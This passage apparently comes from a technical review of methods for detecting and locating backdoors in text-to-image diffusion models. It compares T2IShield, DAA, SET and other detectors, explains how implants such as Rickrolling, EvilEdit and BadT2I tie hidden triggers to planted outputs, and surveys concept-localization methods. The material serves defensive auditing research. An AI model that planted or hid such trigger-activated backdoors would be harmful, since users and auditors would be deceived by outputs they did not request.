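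Suppose that the trigger is "latte", one of the VillanDiffusion triggers in the study, and the prompt is "a quiet harbour with latte boats at dawn". The first four words produce a harbour, which doesn't match the planted picture. "Latte boats at dawn", then "latte boats", then "latte" each produce the planted picture. The search takes four extra pictures to find the trigger, while testing the eight words separately could have taken eight.

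Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. The best version compared pictures with CLIP, using a similarity threshold of 0.85, and reached an F1 score of 86.4%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of alarms that are right, and R is recall, the share of real cases found.

The search needs only prompts and generated images, so it would also work with black-box access. But it relies on the trigger staying intact when the prompt is split. The midpoint could fall between "beautiful" and "cat", the two halves of an EvilEdit trigger, and splitting a prompt would almost entirely destroy IBA's trigger, which is a sentence structure. A clean prompt can also cause errors if one noun dominates the image so much that half the prompt produces nearly the same result.

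### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues planted Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion implants in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with eight triggers for each. They used 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts for training, and the same number of each for testing. The test triggers and their targets differed from those in training, so a detector could not succeed by memorising particular triggers. The covariance test averaged an F1 of 88.9% over the two implants, and the Frobenius test averaged 86.5%.

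These averages hide a large difference between the implants. The first three columns of figures below come from *T2IShield*. The last is calculated from them, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each implant.

| Test | Implant | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | 8% |
| Frobenius | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% | 49% |
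| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 3% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on VillanDiffusion to its more deceptive triggers, with their uneven intensities, but the triggers can't fully explain the drop. Both tests still catch at least 95% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts, but their precision is lower. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate depends only on how clean prompts score, and clean prompts contain no trigger. The more likely cause is that clean prompts look more suspicious in the VillanDiffusion models than in the Rickrolling ones. The researchers fine-tuned the VillanDiffusion models on a dataset of faces, which may have changed the maps for other subjects.

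Ordinary prompts can also produce overlapping maps in an unmodified model. When Tang and colleagues generated pictures of two things, the two nouns' masks had an average intersection over union of 46.7% for closely related pairs, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and 22.9% for other pairs. An auditor would probably get more false alarms from prompts that name closely related things.

### How often an alarm is right

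About four in five of the covariance test's alarms were correct (a precision of 80.2%), but this figure depends on half the test prompts containing a trigger. The covariance test caught 950 of 1,000 triggered prompts. At 80.2% precision, that implies about 1,185 alarms, of which about 235 were false. Since there were also 1,000 clean prompts, the false-alarm rate was about 23%.

Now suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger. Among a million prompts, 1,000 are triggered and 999,000 are clean. The detector catches 950 of the first group and wrongly flags about 234,000 of the second, so only about 0.4% of its alarms are right, or one in 250. In general, if a share p of prompts is triggered, the detector has recall r and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of correct alarms is

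p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the covariance test's 3% on Rickrolling, fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this problem in computer security and argues that the false-alarm rate is what limits a system for detecting break-ins.

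The halving search should remove some of the false alarms, but it is slow. In the study's timings, generating a picture took 14 seconds, the covariance test added 0.04 seconds and the search took 39 seconds. Wang and colleagues consider the search time well controlled because the detector sends only a small subset of prompts to the search. But if it sends 23% of clean prompts, the search adds an average of about nine seconds per clean prompt, roughly two thirds of the time needed to generate the picture.

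An auditor who can collect many prompts can check whether the search keeps finding the same word, as it should with a real trigger. A repeated word would be much stronger evidence than a single alarm, particularly if it has nothing to do with the pictures, because false alarms should lead the search to many different words.

### What has to be in place first

T2IShield needs white-box access to read the maps, and it needs somebody to type the trigger. Until a triggered prompt arrives, a backdoored model gives it nothing to find. In terms of the five audit questions, it addresses the first two, whether an input sets off an implant and which word is the trigger. It does not identify the component that carries the implant, since assimilation appears both when the text encoder is at fault and when a LoRA is. (Wang and colleagues also used concept-editing methods to disable the triggers they had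 found.)

The group's later method, AMDET, doesn't need a triggered prompt. Wang and colleagues insert an artificial vector into 4,000 ordinary prompts. They adjust it until the token vectors within each prompt become alike and the encoder's output differs both from what the prompt would normally give and from the output of a trusted clean encoder. If they find such a vector, they feed it to Stable Diffusion, and the resulting pictures resemble the planted target, which is close to blind discovery. On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean fine-tuned encoders, the method averaged 91.9% precision and 88.9% recall.

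AMDET covers only text encoders, and only triggers that always force the same target. It also needs a clean encoder for comparison. When Wang and colleagues removed that comparison, recall fell to zero. This is consistent with the CNN competition, where the two winning teams also had a clean network to compare with. Wang and colleagues also found a vector with the same effect as a planted trigger in OpenAI's original CLIP, where nobody had planted anything, so they had to add a check on how smoothly the score changes around the vector. Natural triggers like this one caused false alarms throughout TrojAI.

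T2IShield still needs examples of known implants. Its covariance classifier is trained on labelled examples, and Wang and colleagues also used such examples to help choose the threshold for the Frobenius test, which they describe as training-free. To check how much this matters, they trained on one implant and tested on another. A covariance classifier trained only on VillanDiffusion caught 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts, compared with 85.8% for one trained on both. A Frobenius threshold set only on Rickrolling caught 71.0% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts, compared with 95.8% for one set on both, although it raised fewer false alarms. Detection therefore transfers partly between these two implants, but both cause assimilation. Newer implants cause less of it, and Wang and colleagues developed Dynamic Attention Analysis because T2IShield fails to detect them.

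## Attention-based detectors tested on five kinds of implant

T2IShield averages each word's cross-attention map over all the denoising steps, which discards the order in which the maps change. Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), from the same group, uses that order. Wang and colleagues tested it on Rickrolling, IBA, EvilEdit, BadT2I and VillanDiffusion. Other groups have since published their own detectors and rerun the older ones for comparison, so the same detector now has several published scores on the same implant, some of which differ greatly.

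### How fast the end marker's map changes

In a clean run, attention moves from the end marker, which summarises the prompt, to the individual words as the picture forms. The marker's attention map therefore changes faster than the average map. When the prompt contains a trigger, the marker's map tends to change more slowly than the average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to force one particular pattern, so attention takes longer to spread to the rest of the prompt.

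The simpler version of the method, DAA-I, turns this into a score. If Mᵢ(j) is the map of token i at step j, the map's change over one step is

dᵢ(j) = ‖Mᵢ(j + 1) − Mᵢ(j)‖

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, as in T2IShield. With L tokens, the last of which is the end marker, the score is

DAA-I = Σⱼ [ d_L(j) − (1/(L − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤L dᵢ(j) ]

The outer sum covers steps 3 to 5, and a low score is suspicious. Suppose that in one step of a clean run the end marker's map changes by 0.010 and the other maps change by 0.006 on average. That step adds 0.004 to the score, and three such steps give 0.012. If the marker's map changes by only 0.003 per step, the total is −0.009. (These numbers are invented. The real threshold is 0.00048, and most triggered prompts score below zero.)

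DAA-S also takes account of how the maps relate to each other. It treats them as nodes in a network, with stronger links between maps that are more alike, and gives each node a number x, its state. The states change according to

dX/dt = FX + cAX

where X lists all the states, F pulls each one towards zero, A pulls linked states towards each other, and c sets the strength of the second effect. DAA-S solves the equation numerically and uses the change in each token's state in place of dᵢ(j). Wang and colleagues prove that the states settle down over time. The proof does not show that triggered prompts score lower than clean ones, which is an experimental finding.

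The average AUC of DAA-S fell from 87.67% to 64.34% when Wang and colleagues used the start marker token instead of the end marker. The method needs only the first five or six denoising steps, so it can stop a suspicious prompt before the model finishes the image. It took about 0.4 seconds or less per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield.

### Results on the five implants

Wang and colleagues trained six versions of each implant in Stable Diffusion v1.4, each with a different trigger. They used four versions to choose DAA's settings and thresholds, and kept the other two for testing. They made the clean prompts by removing the trigger from the triggered ones, and discarded triggered prompts that had failed to produce the target.

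The table gives the F1 scores. The norm and covariance tests are the two halves of T2IShield, and UFID is a black-box detector that compares images generated from altered versions of a prompt.

| Implant | Norm test | Covariance test | UFID | DAA-I | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.94% | 97.60% | 81.78% | 95.72% | 98.96% |
| IBA | 0.71% | 0% | 0% | 56.69% | 66.67% |
| EvilEdit | 7.75% | 1.71% | 19.67% | 75.26% | 74.82% |
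| BadT2I | 22.22% | 0% | 5.19% | 50.00% | 60.47% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.00% | 88.02% | 65.71% | 95.16% | 96.51% |
| Average | 41.52% | 37.47% | 34.47% | 74.57% | 79.49% |

DAA-S averages an F1 of 79.49%, compared with 41.52% for the best earlier method. F1 is easy to misread, because when half the prompts in a test contain a trigger, a detector that flags every prompt scores 66.7% (50% precision and 100% recall). DAA-S just matches that score on IBA and falls below it on BadT2I.

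The thresholds also favour DAA. Wang and colleagues chose DAA's thresholds on other versions of the same five implants, but they left the norm test at its original threshold of 2.5 and used a covariance classifier that had already been trained. The gap in AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is much smaller than the gap in F1. DAA-S averages 87.67% AUC and the norm test averages 79.99%, so most of the difference in F1 probably comes from the choice of thresholds.

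### A good AUC with an F1 of zero

On IBA, the covariance test has an F1 of zero and an AUC of 81.46%. It flagged none of the triggered prompts, although it usually ranked them as more suspicious than clean ones.

Both can be true because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three triggered prompts have suspicion scores of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and three clean prompts have scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.32. The triggered prompt has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt, so the AUC is 89%. But if the threshold was set at 0.5 because triggered prompts for an earlier implant scored 0.7 or more, the detector flags nothing.

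The norm test has the same problem on IBA, with an AUC of 94.12% and an F1 of 0.71%. A published AUC therefore shows how well a detector could do with the right threshold, but an auditor who has never seen the implant has no triggered examples from which to set it.

Setting the threshold from clean prompts alone, as most of the newer detectors do, does not always work. Wang and colleagues set UFID's threshold from 3,000 clean prompts, and UFID still caught nothing on IBA.

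### SET: rescaling attention and watching the response

DAA observes a normal run of the model. SET, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, introduced, interferes with the run and measures the reaction. It multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before the softmax, so that a cross-attention layer computes

R(λ) = softmax(λS)V

With λ = 1 the layer works normally. A small λ evens out the attention across words, and a large one gives nearly all of it to the word with the highest score. In the "boat on lake" example, "boat" has 0.79 of the weight at one location. With λ = 0.2 its share falls to 0.43, and with λ = 7 it rises to almost 1.

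SET records the mean squared difference between R(λ) and R(1) in selected U-Net layers over the first five denoising steps, for λ = 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. It also rescales the attention between image locations, which makes the differences larger.

A formula for a simplified case with two words shows why a trigger might change the response. If the words have scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, then

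dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

If a trigger makes the two values nearly equal, as it might when a corrupted text encoder gives every token similar content, rescaling hardly changes the output. A trigger that increases the contrast between the values would make rescaling change the output more. Li and colleagues find that whether a trigger strengthens or weakens this response depends on the implant, so SET cannot simply flag large responses.

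Instead, it learns what is normal. A small network turns each prompt's measurements into a point z, and SET trains this network on 1,000 clean prompts so that their points gather around a fixed centre c. The training minimises

R² + (1/νN) · Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

Here R is the radius of the normal region (not the layer's response), N is the number of clean prompts, and ν controls how many of them may fall outside the region. SET flags any new prompt that falls outside this region, so it needs no triggered examples for training, unlike T2IShield's covariance test.

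Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem. For λ close to 1, the average response of a group of prompts is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ measures the group's sensitivity to rescaling. If clean and triggered prompts have different values of Γ, their average responses must differ near λ = 1. But an auditor would want to know whether the values differ, and Li and colleagues say in their appendix that they assume this and do not derive it. They also say that the approximation need not hold far from λ = 1, while SET uses values from 0.2 to 20. The case for SET therefore depends on its experiments.

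In those experiments, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, SET has the highest average AUROC at 95.1%, followed by DAA-S at 86.0%. SET scores at least 99.6% on Rickrolling, BadT2I and VillanDiffusion, 92.9% on IBA and 83.4% on EvilEdit. Its accuracy is far lower on the last two, at 64.9% and 65.1% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would classify about 85% of prompts correctly on IBA and 75% on EvilEdit. The radius that SET learns from clean prompts therefore seems to be a poor threshold for these two implants.

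The results also depend heavily on SET's settings. When Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the average AUROC fell from 95.1% to between 14.3% and 77.6%. Training on 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000 lowered it to 44.5%, worse than guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the normal region too large, but 200 more seem unlikely to do so much damage. Unstable training, or settings that happen to suit these five implants, seems more likely. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no labelled triggers to tune the settings on.

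DAA-S has a similar weakness. Its F1 on the training implants is 83.46% with the best choice of steps and close to zero with some other choices.

### Signals outside attention

Several detectors don't rely on attention. UFID needs only the finished pictures. It makes small changes to the prompt, generates a picture from each version (15 per prompt in Wang and colleagues' tests), and treats unusually similar pictures as a sign of a trigger. This works when the target is one fixed image. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it fails when a trigger only swaps one object for another, because the rest of the picture still follows the prompt and the pictures vary as much as clean ones do. The black-box method proposed in that paper lists the objects in the picture, compares them with the objects in the prompt, and checks whether any mismatch persists when other parts of the prompt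 change. An auditor can then learn what the trigger did, as well as that something is wrong.

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) present NaviT2I, which masks one word at a time, runs only the first denoising step, and measures how much activations change throughout the network. A word with an unusually large effect is probably part of a trigger. The check takes 7% to 14% of the time needed to generate a picture. To justify using only the first step, the researchers switched prompts partway through a 50-step run. The picture followed the earlier prompt even when that prompt covered fewer steps.

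NaviT2I does well when the trigger is a word or character. In Li and colleagues' SET experiments, it scored at least 99.5% AUROC on Rickrolling, BadT2I and VillanDiffusion, but only 54.9% on IBA. The low score makes sense because IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, so no single word should stand out.

TNC-Detect, the detector in *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), computes the mean squared difference between the model's noise predictions at neighbouring steps and compares it with the normal range at that step, estimated from 500 clean prompts. An auditor needs a log of the predictions but not the model's weights, so a company could allow the audit without handing over its model. The clean prompts must use the same guidance strength as the prompts under test, since guidance changes the size of the predictions.

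TNC-Detect flags a prompt if any step it checks is out of range, so every step adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of 30 steps had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 14% of clean prompts would be flagged. The method therefore uses margins of 2.5 to 6 standard deviations, with wider margins at the steps where clean predictions vary least. Its average AUROC over five test cases was 90.8%, compared with 84.4% for NaviT2I.

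These cases included an implant made with DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The implant's traces appeared mostly in the middle or late steps. NaviT2I, which uses only the first step, scored 65.8%, and TNC-Detect scored 81.3%.

The newest of these detectors, NDDL, combines several signals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, trained a network on clean runs to predict how summaries of the attention, the partly formed image and the predicted noise change from one step to the next. NDDL treats large prediction errors as suspicious. On BadT2I, the AUROC was 62.3% with the attention summaries alone, 59.5% with the image summaries alone and 62.9% with the noise summaries alone, but 99.2% with all three together. The middle steps were the most informative and the early ones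 the least, which is a concern for DAA, SET and NaviT2I because they use only early steps.

NDDL can also locate the trigger. It replaces each word with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" and "of", and checks whether the suspicion score falls. It recovered the whole trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was a sentence. That sentence was always "I like this photo.", which made it easier to find than IBA's trigger. NDDL's tests did not include IBA's trigger.

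Like T2IShield, all these methods need a prompt that already contains the trigger, so none of them offers blind discovery.

### The same test, two very different scores

The next table gives AUROC figures from the DAA and SET experiments, with the DAA figure first in each cell. All the experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Implant | Norm test | Covariance test | UFID | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
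| Rickrolling | 99.98 / 99.9 | 99.57 / 99.9 | 98.32 / 37.4 | 99.80 / 96.0 |
| IBA | 94.12 / 40.9 | 81.46 / 5.5 | 65.59 / 13.7 | 97.54 / 78.3 |
| EvilEdit | 57.06 / 36.3 | 64.45 / 45.0 | 53.13 / 49.0 | 80.19 / 76.6 |
| BadT2I | 59.86 / 72.3 | 50.27 / 99.8 | 70.12 / 28.7 | 61.26 / 97.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.91 / 73.3 | 95.80 / 96.1 | 99.36 / 99.9 | 99.49 / 82.0 |

The same detector can score very differently on the same implant in the two sets of experiments. The norm test is excellent on IBA in one set but worse than guessing in the other, and the covariance test ranges from useless to almost perfect on BadT2I. These differences can disappear in the averages: DAA-S averages 87.67% in the first set and 86.0% in the second, although its scores on BadT2I differ by 36 points.

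For BadT2I, part of the explanation may be that the two groups tested different implants under the same name. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of implants in diffusion models, lists three versions of BadT2I, which add a patch, replace an object or change the style. Wang and colleagues used the version that replaces an object, which works only when the prompt contains the right object. For example, it turns a dog into a cat when an invisible character precedes "dog". Li and colleagues inserted the trigger into randomly chosen captions and describe the implant as not tied to specific text, so they probably used the patch or style version.

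The caption dataset and the base model are less likely causes. The Backdoor Sentinel experiments also used MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and Stable Diffusion v1.4. In those experiments, the covariance test scored 51.4% on BadT2I with a single-token trigger. However, a different choice of training examples could change the test's score considerably.

The groups also chose their clean prompts differently, which could affect the results. Wang and colleagues compared triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger. For most implants, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 captions and put triggers into half of them, so the clean and triggered prompts described different scenes. For EvilEdit, the triggered prompts all came from captions that mention a cat, while the clean ones were random captions, so a detector could score well or badly on that test because it reacts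 to cats.

IBA is the most puzzling case. The covariance test's AUROC of 5.5% means that it separated clean and triggered prompts well but ranked them backwards, since reversing its scores would give 94.5%. This suggests a systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or grammar, which may have little to do with the implant. Length could also affect the norm test, because each word in a longer prompt gets less attention, which tends to bring the maps closer together and make the prompt look more suspicious. Researchers can't insert a sentence structure into a random caption as they would a character, so the two research teams may have built very different test sets for IBA.

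Wang and colleagues also removed triggered prompts that failed to produce the target, which should make detection easier. Li and colleagues do not describe a similar step.

Scores from other groups widen the range further. NaviT2I's AUROC on EvilEdit is 70.8% in the SET experiments, 74.8% in the Backdoor Sentinel experiments and 95.5% in the NDDL experiments. DAA-S, SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL each have the best average in the paper that introduced them, but no single test includes all four.

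A few results are consistent across experiments. The norm and covariance tests score above 99% on Rickrolling in both sets of experiments, and UFID scores at least 98% on VillanDiffusion in three papers. In both attacks, the trigger replaces the whole picture. EvilEdit is hard for nearly every detector to catch in the DAA, SET and Backdoor Sentinel experiments, where no AUROC in the main comparisons exceeds 84%.

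### Tests on diffusion transformers

Some of these detectors do have results on diffusion transformers, which most current models use. The table shows the AUROC figures from two papers.

| Detector | Model | Implant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | BadT2I, token trigger | 50.5% |
| NaviT2I | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | BadT2I, sentence trigger | 50.5% |
| TNC-Detect | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | BadT2I, token trigger | 83.0% |
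| TNC-Detect | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | BadT2I, sentence trigger | 92.1% |
| UFID | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Rickrolling | 40.1% |
| NaviT2I | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Rickrolling | 82.5% |
| NDDL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Rickrolling | 92.7% |

The first four rows come from the Backdoor Sentinel experiments and the rest from the NDDL experiments. Zhai and colleagues also report that NaviT2I works on transformers, but in these later tests its performance ranges from chance to fairly good. The model and the implant both changed between the two papers, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Rickrolling is a limited test of the new design because its implant is in the text encoder, not the transformer.

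Wang and colleagues had to adapt TNC-Detect for Stable Diffusion 3, which does not predict noise directly. They compared the partly formed images at neighbouring steps instead of the predicted noise.

None of these papers reports a transformer result for T2IShield, DAA or SET, the three detectors that rely on attention alone. NDDL uses the joint attention weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only as one of its three signals. SET takes its measurements from particular blocks of the U-Net, so applying it to a transformer would require choosing new layers and probably new scaling factors. T2IShield and DAA would also need to be adapted to joint attention.

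## Causal tracing and LocoGen: finding the layers that control a concept

The fifth audit question is which part of the model carries the implant, and a correct alarm from any of these detectors leaves it open. Researchers have studied the same question for ordinary concepts, mostly so that they can edit the layers responsible. For example, they look for the layers that make Stable Diffusion paint like Van Gogh when a prompt asks for it. Two of their methods, causal tracing and LocoGen, interfere with one part of the model and measure how the picture changes.

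### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Researchers first used causal tracing to look for facts in language models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to Stable Diffusion v1.4. For a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", the method generates the picture in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model works normally, and the program saves the output of every layer at every denoising step.
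2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before the text encoder processes them. The model no longer follows that part of the prompt.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the output of one layer with the saved output from the clean run. If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal.

The program repeats the third run for each layer in turn. Basu and colleagues tested 70 U-Net layers, including every type, and 24 text encoder layers. Their captions covered objects (168 captions), styles (560), colours (560) and actions. They left out viewpoint and object count because the unmodified model often gets these wrong.

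They scored each picture with CLIP-Score, which measures how similar CLIP judges an image and a caption to be. The indirect effect of a layer is

|CLIP-Score(restored picture) − CLIP-Score(corrupted picture)|

In a made-up example, the corrupted picture scores 0.20, and restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29 while restoring another raises it to 0.21. The effects are 0.09 and 0.01, so the first layer matters more. Because the corrupted picture is the same for every layer, Basu and colleagues compared only the scores of the restored pictures. To choose a cut-off, they asked people whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts for each attribute.

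### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

The causal layers were spread widely through the U-Net, with more in the second half, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, which mixes information between image locations, was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Basu and colleagues conclude that cross-attention layers are not causally important, but they also found that one in the middle of the network was causal for actions.

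This is surprising because the prompt can enter the U-Net only through cross-attention. The result for style suggests an explanation, since the first self-attention layer comes before any cross-attention layer and no text has reached it within the current step. Anything it holds about Van Gogh must come from the partly formed image that earlier steps produced. Restoring this layer at every step therefore copies traces of the clean picture into the corrupted run, which shows that the layer carries the style but not that its weights store it.

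In another experiment consistent with this, Basu and colleagues restored a single ResNet layer (a group of convolutions) and replaced the whole caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. Restoring that one layer still brought back the right object.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Only one location was causal for all four attributes: the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). The same was true in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

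Basu and colleagues then edited the model at this location. Their method, DiffQuickFix, changes one matrix in the causal layer so that the encoder treats "Van Gogh" like "painting". It calculates the new matrix from a formula, without training, in under a second. Edits to the encoder's other self-attention layers did not have this effect, which is good evidence that the causal layer matters. The method could also update facts, such as who is president of the United States. Average similarity to the outdated answers fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and similarity to the correct answers rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

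The edit did not remove all of the model's information about a concept. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" was an exception that still produced it. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the Eiffel Tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. The edit blocks one route from the prompt to the concept, but the U-Net can still generate the concept when a prompt reaches it by another route.

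### Why tracing fails on SDXL and DeepFloyd

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. They found no single causal location in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, another open text-to-image model. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, while DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layers.

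The results suggest that a single causal location appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SDXL uses two encoders, so repairing a layer in one probably leaves damaged vectors from the other in the encoded prompt.

DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, lets information flow in both directions between tokens. In CLIP, information flows only forwards, so the last token of "Van Gogh" can collect everything about the name. In T5, other tokens hold part of that information, so repairing one token may not be enough. These explanations are plausible, but each rests on a single model.

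### LocoGen: a different prompt for a few layers

LocoGen, a method that Basu and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with a prompt that produces the concept. It then removes the concept by giving a few adjacent cross-attention layers the text vectors of a different prompt.

1. Write a set of prompts that contain the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a matching set that replaces it with something generic, such as "a painting".
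2. Choose a window of m adjacent cross-attention layers. Generate each picture with the generic prompt in those layers and the original prompt in all the others.
3. Compute the CLIP-Score between each picture and its original prompt, and average the scores.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat. The window with the lowest average is the answer, since the concept has faded most there. For facts, compare the pictures with the updated prompt instead, and take the highest average.

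The window size m is the smallest one for which some window passes a chosen threshold.

A model with M cross-attention layers has M − m + 1 windows of m adjacent layers. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so windows of three give 70 − 3 + 1 = 68 candidates. (The earlier tracing experiment also involved 70 layers, but those were all the layers that Basu and colleagues tested in a smaller U-Net, not just cross-attention.) With 20 prompts, the search needs 1,360 pictures. Testing every possible set of three layers would mean 54,740 candidates and more than a million pictures. Searching only adjacent layers could miss a concept that depends on two layers far apart.

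The table gives the first layer of the best window.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Depends on the prompt | 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

LocoGen uses windows of two cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1.5, which has 16 such layers. In SDXL, the windows contain three layers for style and five for objects. (For facts, the paper gives three in one place and five in another.) In DeepFloyd, the layers that control style differ from one artist to the next, so an auditor can't look up a single set of style layers.

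OpenJourney is a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its windows match those of v1.5, and Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that their location depends more on the architecture than on the training data. But the two models probably also share most of their weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the earlier training.

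Five people checked the windows by comparing 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the intervention, and rating the change from 1 to 5. Basu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1, including slight changes. Ratings of 4 or 5 were much less common for styles (37.5%) than for objects (62%) or facts (87%).

They also built an editing method, LocoEdit, which changes the key and value matrices in the chosen window. It worked on the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SDXL. On DeepFloyd the edits produced meaningless pictures, even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled the concept. Finding the right layers is not always enough to edit a concept.

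### Why the two methods disagree

Causal tracing suggests that cross-attention layers hardly matter in Stable Diffusion v1, while LocoGen can remove a style by changing the input to two of them. Both results can be correct because they come from different experiments.

Suppose a style appears only if two layers both receive "Van Gogh". Restoring one of them in a corrupted run does not bring the style back, because the other is still corrupted, so both layers look unimportant in causal tracing. But giving either layer a different prompt in a normal run removes the style. If either layer alone is enough to produce the style, the results are reversed, because restoring one layer brings the style back and changing one layer's prompt does not remove it.

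| What the style needs | Restore one layer in a corrupted run | Change one layer in a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | No style | Style disappears |
| Either layer | Style returns | Style remains |

Basu and colleagues describe this as a difference between indirect and direct effects. Causal tracing measures the indirect effect, which is how much restoring one layer undoes the damage from a corrupted prompt. LocoGen measures the direct effect, which is how much the picture changes when some layers receive different text. LocoGen tests only cross-attention layers, so it cannot identify a ResNet layer, while causal tracing restores one layer at a time and can miss layers that work as a group.

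So the question of where a model stores Van Gogh's style has no single answer, because it depends on what the auditor wants to do. Someone who wants to block a concept needs layers where a change removes it. A layer that can restore the concept in a corrupted run may not help with that.

### Scoring individual weights

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, look at individual weights instead of layers. They want to know how much worse the model would draw a concept if they set one weight to zero. Doing this separately for hundreds of millions of weights is impractical, so they estimate the effect of each weight wᵢ as

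wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

Here J measures how strongly the model responds to the concept, and the derivative is the rate at which J changes with the weight. To remove a concept, Nguyen and colleagues define J as the average squared difference between the noise predictions for the concept and for an empty prompt. If a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is 0.2, setting the weight to zero should lower J by about 0.1. If the derivative is −0.2, setting the weight to zero should raise J by about 0.1, which means the weight suppresses the concept. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the weights.

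To test the scores, they removed the top 0.1% of weights for each of ten object classes in Stable Diffusion v1.4. An image classifier recognised the target object in 78% of pictures before the removal and 2% afterwards. Its accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78% to 71%. Removing weights with negative scores had the opposite effect. For example, the share of chain saw pictures the classifier recognised rose from 69% to 98%.

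These results came from the feed-forward layers, which process each image location separately. Choosing weights from the cross-attention layers instead worked much worse. The classifier still recognised the target in 25% of pictures, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 42%. This third method therefore identifies a different location from the previous two in the same family of models.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a small number of weights store each concept, but their own attack tests weaken this claim. Attackers with access to the edited models found prompts that brought the concept back in 18% to 69% of attempts, so at least part of the knowledge was stored elsewhere.

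### Localizing concepts in diffusion transformers

Nguyen and colleagues also tried their method on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. They removed at most 0.03% of the weights, and a detector found 69% fewer instances of nudity in images generated from one standard set of prompts. The same procedure reduced detections by 87% on SDXL.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the idea behind LocoGen to three transformers. A transformer consists of a series of blocks, and Zarei and colleagues first measure how much a word contributes to each image location in each block:

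contribution = ‖ Σₕ aₕ vₕ Wₕ ‖

Here aₕ is the attention weight in head h, vₕ is the word's value vector, and Wₕ is the matrix that turns the head's result into part of the block's output. Unlike a cross-attention map, this measure includes the value vectors. Zarei and colleagues average the contributions over locations, prompts and random seeds, and choose the highest-scoring blocks. They then give those blocks a generic prompt to see whether the concept disappears.

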